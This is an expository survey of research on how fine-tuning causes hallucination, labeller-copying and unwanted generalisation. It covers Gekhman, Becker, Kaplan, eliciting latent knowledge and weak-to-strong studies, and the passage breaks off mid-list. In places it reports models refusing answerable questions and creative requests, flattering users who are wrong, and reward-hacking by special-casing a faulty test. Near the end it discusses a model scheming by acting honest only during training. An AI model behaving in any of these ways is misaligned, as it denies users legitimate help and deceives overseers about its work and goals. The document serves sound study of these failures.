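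Causal confusion remains a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent examples, including robot controllers that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It reports that each case has needed its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Some researchers instead attribute these failures to feedback between a model's actions and its later inputs, rather than to confusion about causes. The brake-light example involves both, since the feedback does harm only because the network relies on the light.

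### When the demonstrator has more information

The opposite mismatch occurs when the demonstrator uses information that the model never receives. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who can hear car horns while the imitator learns from pictures alone. The driver may then respond differently to the same view of the road, and the imitator cannot tell why from the pictures.

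Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what a perfect imitator does in this situation. It averages over everything the demonstrator might have known. If $h$ stands for the hidden information, the lowest loss comes from

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, h).$$

The first factor is the probability of each possible $h$ given what the model sees, and the second is what the demonstrator would do if that $h$ were true. Sampling from this distribution gives the same results as guessing $h$ and then acting as the demonstrator would after observing it.

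Their example of the poisoned doors shows how costly this can be. Suppose there are eleven doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it but needs a code, which is always the same and which a student could discover by trial and error. One of the other ten, chosen afresh each time, has a reward of 2, and the remaining nine each cost 2 points. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it immediately. A student who doesn't know should use the code and collect 1. The student who imitates the teacher instead opens one of the ten doors at random, for an average reward of

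$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1.6.$$

More demonstrations only bring the student closer to choosing each of the ten doors a tenth of the time. The teacher never chooses the door with the code, so giving that door any probability raises the loss.

A language model can be in the student's position. Suppose a demonstrator looks up where a little-known chemist was born and writes "She was born in Lyon", while the model has no way to choose between 20 equally plausible towns. The model minimises its loss by giving each town a probability of 5%. It then states whichever town it samples as flatly as the demonstrator did, and is wrong 95% of the time. Like the door with the code, "I'm not sure" is the safe choice for someone who lacks the information, but the demonstrations never show it.

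The model's probabilities in this example are well calibrated, since each town has a 5% chance of being right. But its wording is miscalibrated because it expresses the demonstrator's certainty, and a reader sees only one sentence, not the 19 alternatives.

A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes different errors. If people use a calculator for sums that the model could do unaided, a model that imitates them will use one when it doesn't need to. The same demonstrator can know more than the model about one subject and less about another, so a single dataset may teach the model to be overconfident about the first and needlessly cautious about the second.

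### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a language model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. If the model already has the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to give that answer teaches it to answer from the graph. If it has never encountered the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training it to answer *Solo* teaches it to answer without having the fact. The people who write the target answers usually can't tell whether the model has the fact.

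Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in more detail. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm or good. If it generalises instead, it learns to make up answers of the right kind. Goldberg concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that reinforcement learning is necessary, because it can penalise invented answers. "Lie" is too strong, since the argument doesn't require the model to represent its answer as false. Goldberg added that a model trained on another model's replies can also pick up that model's refusals, and decline questions it could have answered.

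Commenters on the post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might just teach it the missing fact. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had reported fewer hallucinations after SFT than before. The commenter who raised this second objection asked for convincing experiments.

### Learning facts the model did not have

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim on short factual questions. They first had to determine which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they collected one answer built from the most probable tokens and 16 answers sampled at random, which makes 170 answers per question. A fact was unknown if all 170 were wrong. They divided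 the known facts into three grades according to how often the most probable answer was right:

| Grade | Most probable answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right, but a sampled answer was | 17% |
| Unknown | never right, and no sampled answer was | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known training examples but only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example and its accuracy on new questions had fallen, more so for training sets with more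 unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear equation. If $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole training set, and $u$ is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples, then

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

For a training set that is half unknown, the equation implies that learning the unknown half costs about 4.2 percentage points. The measured accuracy on that training set fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, the same difference. (This is a check on how well the line fits, not independent evidence, because the equation was fitted to the same experiments.)

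An average over all test questions hides how much accuracy can fall on some of them. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on highly known questions, which the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

This answers the objection about updating all the weights, at least for short factual questions. The model did eventually learn the new facts, but as it learned them it made more errors on other questions, including kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's explanation that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge.

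Training only on the best-known facts was not ideal either. Peak accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on the "maybe known" facts, which seem to teach the model to retrieve facts it recalls less reliably.

### What a model says when it does not know

Those experiments mostly tested whether the model kept what it knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the guessing account more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by changing the target answers for unfamiliar questions. They reasoned that a model that can't connect an unfamiliar question with its answer can still lower the loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. After training, it should then give the same "blind guess" to unfamiliar questions.

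Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on multiple-choice questions, some of them unfamiliar to the model. In one training set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C, while the familiar questions still used all four letters. On new questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the right answer when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

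A second experiment used trivia questions with written answers. When every target was the true answer, the model gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the targets of unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply instead. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned without regard to familiarity, gave that reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

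The comparison shows that the targets have to express doubt about questions that the particular model being trained can't answer. Adding a few expressions of doubt without regard to what the model knows isn't enough, because the examples won't support a rule that connects expressing doubt with not knowing the answer. A dataset written for one model may therefore be wrong for another that knows different things.

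Gekhman and colleagues tried the same change of targets, relabelling half the training set "I don't know". Their model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57% of questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. More training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically solve the problem either, because rewards, like supervised targets, have to make abstaining worthwhile. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model learned to guess when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, and to abstain when it scored 0. Under the second rule, abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 60%.

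### Keeping the targets within the model's knowledge

Ordinary fine-tuning data consists of long responses that mix known and unknown claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) study how to remove the unknown ones, an approach they call knowledge-aligned SFT. Their method splits each target response into separate claims and has another language model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to at most two contradict it. A language model then rewrites the target without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

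To test whether the unknown claims cause the problem, Becker and colleagues built three training sets for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the sets differed in what share of the answers' factual claims the base model knew. The researchers then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other entities, and checked the claims against Wikipedia or web searches.

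| Claims in training answers that the base model knew | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share of biography claims supported | Other descriptions refused | Share of those claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

The difference in refusals after training probably arose because the examples supported different rules. The number of refusals in training can't explain it. In the first set, the model could recall the facts in the answers, and the refusals were for prompts about which it could recall too little, so the data fitted the rule "refuse when you don't know". In the other two sets, many answers stated things the model didn't know, so the same refusals no longer separated what it knew from what it didn't. Something similar happened when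 Kang and colleagues assigned "I don't know" without regard to familiarity.

Increasing the proportion of known claims in the training set from none to half made almost no difference to the share of biography claims that were supported, but increasing it from half to all raised that share by 12 percentage points. With only three training sets, it is hard to tell where the improvement begins, but removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

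Much of the improvement in factuality came from answering less. Becker and colleagues also report a score that averages the share of supported claims over all 500 biographies, counting a refusal as fully supported. This score was 69.9% with only known claims in training and 38.4% with none. Without refusals, the scores are about 47% and 38%. Even the remaining gap may partly reflect which people the model declined to describe, since obscure people are the hardest to describe accurately. Unsupported claims fell from about 5,700 to about 2,500, and supported claims fell from 3,680 to 2,679.

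The full method also made the model refuse questions it should have answered. Becker and colleagues measured this with three tests that contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have a false premise, and others mention things that don't exist. The rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Test | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary SFT | Knowledge-aligned | Answerable questions refused: ordinary SFT | Knowledge-aligned |
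|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Nouns replaced with invented ones | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The knowledge-aligned model refused about twice as many answerable questions in each test. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which need few facts. It had apparently learned a somewhat broader rule than "refuse when you don't know". It performed about as well as the ordinary model on programming and mathematics tests.

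Using the model's own writing as targets did not solve the problem. The earlier method FLAME replaces human answers to factual questions with text from the base model, on the assumption that this text will mostly contain facts the model learned in pretraining. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, 34.0% of the biography claims from the FLAME-trained model were supported, against 36.0% after ordinary SFT. The base model's text also contains fabricated claims, and training on them encourages more. Checking the base model's claims against Wikipedia before training raised the supported share to 42.3%.

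### New facts that overwrite old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This makes hallucination a kind of forgetting, and they look for its cause in how the model stores facts.

They first repeated the earlier experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall without the unknown facts in training.

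To separate the possible causes, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. The researchers argue that if the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of place should do similar harm, because it had no prior knowledge of either. If it were running out of storage, the number of facts should matter most.

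With a million new facts, the blended names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points. The identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of the number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that learning new facts makes a model less accurate on old ones when it represents the subjects of both in similar ways.

They then varied the similarity by replacing one or two tokens of each blended name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities (a score of 1 means the representations point in the same direction). Each model then learned 10,000 new facts.

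| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the order. Let $k_j$ be the internal representation of a new place and $k_h$ that of a place the model already knows. One training step on the new place changes the score of country $y$ for the known place by

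$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $u_y$ is the direction in the model's output that favours country $y$, $u_a$ is the direction for the new place's country, and $\bar{u}$ is the average direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets measure overlap. Training the model to place Bergadena in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, and the push is stronger the more similar the model's representations of the two places are. The model stops placing Milan in Italy if enough such pushes raise Greece's score above Italy's.

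The formula predicts the amount of forgetting less well. According to the theory, forgetting depends on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. With the similarities in the table, this product is roughly 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 blended names, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Either the overlap that matters is smaller than the raw similarity suggests, or the theory leaves something out. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts the order.

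Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train on both known and unknown facts with a second term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The added term grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets the term's strength. With this term, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Keeping the weights close to their earlier values worked much less well. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protects the known facts, because the model then learns almost none of the new ones. This method is therefore suitable only when the model doesn't need new facts.

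Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a widely used dataset of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with training only the attention layers. Self-distillation did not make the model worse at following instructions.

### What remains of the guessing account

The two 2026 studies both describe their subject as hallucination caused by SFT, but Becker and colleagues count every unsupported claim, including claims about people the base model knew nothing about, while Kaplan and colleagues count only the loss of facts the model had. An invented biography of a stranger would therefore add many hallucinations to Becker and colleagues' count and none to Kaplan and colleagues'. If a model forgot which country Milan is in, Kaplan and colleagues would count that as a hallucination, but Becker and colleagues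 would detect it only if Milan came up in an answer.

Kaplan and colleagues' result is strong evidence against guessing as the main explanation for forgotten facts. A habit of guessing equally on every question can't explain why training on a million identifiers did so little harm. The result also weakens what Gekhman and colleagues infer from the spread of errors to other kinds of question, because interference between similar names could cause some of that spread.

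The experiment doesn't rule out a narrower version of the guessing account, in which the model learns to guess only when a question resembles those it was trained to guess on. Blended names resemble real cities and random identifiers don't, so this version predicts the same order of harm as the interference theory.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a mechanism that partly resembles both accounts. They taught language models the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of invented people, which let the researchers know exactly which facts were new to the models. When all the facts of one type were new in fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of that type in the training set greatly reduced this drop. Even a small amount of new data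 was harmful when it was the only data of its type.

Learning new facts made the models attend less to the person's name and rely more on the surrounding words. This may be because an unfamiliar name doesn't help the model predict the answer, while the wording of the question at least indicates what kind of answer to give. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions. A small amount of known data near the end of training restored attention to the names and repaired much of the damage. This suggests many of the old facts were still in the model but had become harder to retrieve, a possibility Kaplan and colleagues also raise.

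The guessing account remains the better explanation of what models do on questions beyond their knowledge. Interference between stored facts doesn't obviously explain why the same number of refusals in training led to 214 refused biographies in one case and 4 in another. It also doesn't explain why Kang and colleagues' model turned to B and C when it didn't know the answer. However, Becker and colleagues' controlled comparison used only one base model and one dataset, and their training answers contained fewer claims when all the factual claims were unknown.

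The two problems have different remedies. Self-distillation helps a model retain facts it already knows, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it makes a model admit when it doesn't know about a person. Removing unknown claims from the training data makes a model more willing to refuse, but it also means the model isn't taught those facts. An experiment that used self-distillation on Becker and colleagues' three datasets, and counted both refusals and forgotten facts, would show how far the two problems can be treated separately.

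## Learning to copy the labeller instead of answering the question

A model that invents birthplaces has learned from people who knew more than it did, but labellers can also know less than the model they are training. Their labels record what they believe, and a model can reproduce those labels either by answering the question or by predicting what the labeller would say. Both routes give the same output when the labeller is right.

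*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety.

### A vault with a question-answering head

A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the first part of a video and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the rest of the video. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

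A sequence of actions that stops a thief produces a good video, but so does one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while the thief leaves with the real one. People judging the videos can't tell the two apart. But the predictor's internal state should differ between them, because a model can hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering in some form.

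Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output head, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Nobody can write reliable labels for the hard cases, so the obvious plan is to fine-tune the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is plain to see, and people are confident of the answers. The trainer hopes that the reporter will then also answer correctly about sequences that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

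### Two reporters with the same loss

To show how the plan could fail, they assume that the predictor and the labeller both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The two networks have different variables. The predictor's might record what is at every point in space, while the labeller's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the thief's bag". At least two reporters then fit the training data:

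- The **direct translator** reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the labeller's. It looks through the points in space for a diamond and reports where it is.
- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions, and infers from them what a person who had seen them would conclude.

| What happens to the diamond | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
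| It stays on its pedestal | present | present | present |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief leaves a glass copy that fools the labeller | present | gone | present |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera undetectably | no label | gone | present |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss. But the owner needs the reporter for cases like the last one.

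The glass copy counts against the direct translator, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the labeller gets 1% of the training questions wrong, always in circumstances that the video reveals. The direct translator ignores those circumstances, so the best it can do is give the true answer a probability of 99% every time. Its average loss is then

$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056.$$

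The human simulator can predict the labeller's mistakes, so its loss can approach zero. If the labeller had instead pressed the wrong key at random 1% of the time, neither reporter could predict the mistakes, and both would have a loss of 0.056. The simulator's advantage therefore depends on how predictable the errors are as well as how common they are.

A reporter could also translate directly except on glass copies, so a few systematic errors need not turn the whole model into a simulator. But each new kind of mistake needs another exception, while a good model of the labeller covers them all. Christiano and colleagues leave labelling mistakes aside for most of their report because the equal loss is already enough of a problem without them.

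### No wish to please

The term "human simulator" describes a computation and doesn't imply that the model wants to please people. A reporter could work out from the video where the diamond is, using everyday assumptions about cameras and thieves, without representing a person. It would agree with people because it used the same evidence in the same way, and it would be wrong about undetectable tampering for the same reason they are. The predictor's state contains the information the reporter needs, but the reporter doesn't read it.

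If the labels are perfect, a model gets the same loss whether it reasons as a person would or predicts what a person will say. If labellers make predictable mistakes, for example because they habitually skim long videos, predicting what they will say gets a lower loss.

Mistaking this behaviour for flattery suggests the wrong remedy. Training a model to be frank, or removing flattery from its data, would not change the answers of a reporter that was not flattering anyone. Its answers would improve only if it used different information.

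### Letting the person who tampers write the labels

In the stars and moons example, new kinds of pictures could rule out the unintended rules. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool a second person who is watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then writes the labels.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could discover. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the example "gone". A reporter that simulates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right and so now has the lower loss.

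The counterexample is a reporter that reasons with human concepts but more thoroughly than any one person. It checks for all 100 vulnerabilities, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It can fit the whole new dataset but would still miss an attack on the camera that relied on transistor behaviour unknown to people.

AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but a reporter could reason with that improved understanding too. The labels are still limited to what the labellers can work out with that help, so a reporter that reasons the same way will match them.

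This counterexample is weak by ordinary engineering standards. Labels from operators would still rule out the cruder simulators, and checking every possibility a person might think of could take more computation than reading the answer from the predictor. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a remedy once they can describe one possible failure, however unlikely.

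Because the data fits both reporters, another approach is to penalise complexity in training so that the simpler one has an advantage. The penalty may favour the direct translator while the predictor is small, because a translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. As the predictor grows and its variables become less like human ones, translation becomes more complicated. The simulator's size depends only on the human network, so beyond some point the penalty favours the simulator. Gradient descent's tendency to learn simple cues could also favour the simulator.

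The Alignment Research Center later invited proposals from the public and awarded $274,000 in prizes. According to its *ELK prize results*, one group of the 197 proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer about any two futures that look identical on camera. But a reporter could earn that reward without becoming more accurate, by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among situations consistent with the video.

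### A user who is always right

A small experiment with a real model produced an ambiguity similar to the one in the imaginary vault. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on problems about the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. In some examples, the user asks for the divisor. In others, the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The proposed answer is always right, so every target confirms it.

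In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) adapted this dataset to test a countermeasure that adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. They kept only the examples in which the user proposes an answer and generated more to reach 1,000. In one, the user thinks the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32. The target response begins "Excellent work!" and then checks the answer with Euclid's method. Dividing 192 by 160 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 160 by 32 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 32.

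After ordinary training on such data, the model more often agreed with users whose answers were wrong. Azarbal and colleagues found a larger increase on divisor problems and other mathematics than on capital cities and medical advice. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so ignorance can't explain the agreement. The same training also made the model better at mathematics. The increase in agreement varied widely between runs, so its direction is more certain than its size.

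The target's word order may have made agreement easier to learn. In the example about 192 and 160, the praise comes before the working. To reach that verdict as intended, the model would have to compute the divisor before writing its first word. Praising every user doesn't require this computation and matches the opening of the target just as well.

The labels here were all correct, but "confirm what is true" and "confirm what the user says" led to the same answer in every example, just as the two reporters give the same answers in the easy cases. Unlike the human simulator, though, a model can agree with everyone without predicting anyone's reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues also point out that a person who read the dataset could have guessed what might go wrong. Most biases in a large fine-tuning dataset are probably harder to spot.

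### Strong students and weak supervisors

To measure how far a model copies a labeller's mistakes, researchers need a labeller whose mistakes they can identify and a model that could do better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as the labeller. They fine-tuned it on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, and for comparison fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

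$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student, which used a newer network's representation of the images, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the student trained on true labels (7.6 of 18.3 points), whereas a student that copied all of AlexNet's answers would have closed none of it.

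The main experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, some of which had millions of times as much pretraining computation as others.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
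| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to show which task is meant. That fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that BERT and T5 needed little evidence to adopt a cue that pretraining had made easy to extract.

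The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the measured agreement was often noticeably higher. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding the peak requires true labels.

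Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suspected that this depended on how easy the errors were to imitate, and tested the idea by training simple classifiers on a language model's representation of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student barely improved on it. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the researchers replaced them with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. The loss calculation for the vault gives the same result, since the true answer is the best prediction of a label whose errors are unpredictable.

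The main results may be too optimistic a guide to training with human labellers. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in pretraining taught their students to predict the mistakes of small language models. Pretraining on human text does give a model a lot of practice at predicting what people say, including when they are wrong. Human errors may therefore be easier to copy, and larger models may copy them more. The students had also probably seen similar questions in pretraining, along with good human answers. The image experiment is reassuring on this second point, because the newer network learned its representation without labels.

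Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also relies on the student's confident predictions usually being right.

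### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse mathematically which errors pass from supervisor to student. In the simplest case, the student learns the closest function to its labels that it can represent. The supervisor's error then splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't:

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

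Here $A$ is the error the student would make even with true labels, and all errors are mean squares. The student reproduces the first part of the supervisor's error in full and filters out the second, $e_{\text{out}}$. It has a lower error than the supervisor only if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is greater than $A$. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

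By this formula, a student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors will do no better than the supervisor. But Burns and colleagues' largest students did better than their supervisors, and copied fewer errors than smaller students did. The formula assumes a linear learner and unlimited data, but a large network trained on limited data may learn the true answer faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also finds, in a different statistical framework, that training on weak labels does not in general converge on the right function.

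Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether a student will improve on its supervisor. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Telling the situations apart requires true labels or some further assumption, and a trainer lacks true labels when a model knows more than its labellers.

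Weak supervision can also fail when the supervisor labels data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor learned from one set of images and then labelled others that differed systematically. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of damage. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on true labels. Its remedy is a trained function that uses a model's internal activations to select which weak labels to use.

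The largest reported improvement came from AI systems doing the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent a week improving on earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reports in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the gain vanished in production. Anthropic also says that the agents reward-hacked in ways it had not anticipated. The agents could use an evaluation server to score their methods, and computing the share of the gap recovered requires true labels, so the task is easier than supervising a model on questions nobody can answer.

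### Giving the right outputs for strategic reasons

A model could also match its targets as part of a plan, unlike the human simulator. Such a model would have a goal of its own, recognise that it is in training, and give the outputs that training rewards because doing so serves that goal. Ajeya Cotra called this "playing the training game" in a 2022 essay. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* concentrates on models that do this to gain power later. Christiano and colleagues see the same difficulty here as in the vault example, because an honest model and a deceptive one can have the same loss.

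When the targets are correct, supervised fine-tuning gives this route no advantage. A strategic model has to work out the same answer as a straightforward one, and also reason about how training works and what output its goal requires. The extra reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so any preference for simpler computations favours the straightforward model. Predictable labelling errors can give the route an advantage, because a model that represents how people produced its labels can then predict them better.

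A model also has less influence over SFT than over reinforcement learning. In RL, an action the model never tries can't be reinforced. In SFT on text from another author, the targets are fixed in advance, so the model can't avoid being trained on them by behaving differently. The model has more influence when developers generate the targets from its own responses.

But SFT may do little to remove a strategic goal that a model already has, perhaps from earlier training. If the model recognises the kind of output the trainer wants, it may already give the targets a high probability. The error signal is then small, as it was for the confident models in the two-weight example, and the updates barely change the model. A model could get a low loss on demonstrations of honest behaviour whether it was honest or only acting honestly during training.

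## Correct outcomes with the wrong reasoning in the training data

When developers fine-tune on text that a model has written, they usually select the good examples by outcome filtering, so that they don't have to read them all. A model writes several solutions to each problem, with a reasoning trace before each final answer. A program or another model checks the final answers, and the developers fine-tune on the solutions that pass. Uesato and colleagues' outcome supervision worked this way, and it let through some solutions with incorrect reasoning.

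The check covers only the result, but the loss covers everything the model wrote. For a trace $r$ followed by an answer $a$,

$$L = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r).$$

The trace is often much longer than the answer, so most of the loss can come from text that nobody has checked. Filtering affects the traces only through their results:

$$p(r \mid x, \text{pass}) = p(r \mid x)\,\frac{p(\text{pass} \mid x, r)}{p(\text{pass} \mid x)}.$$

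Filtering out failures makes a kind of trace rarer only if it leads to failure more often than the average trace. If a model often writes about cheating and then answers honestly, most of that writing stays in the data.

### Honest programs that taught hacking

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn to hack from a dataset without any hacks. They used short Python problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a model can pass every test only by writing a special case for that one, which they counted as a hack.

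The experiment had four steps:

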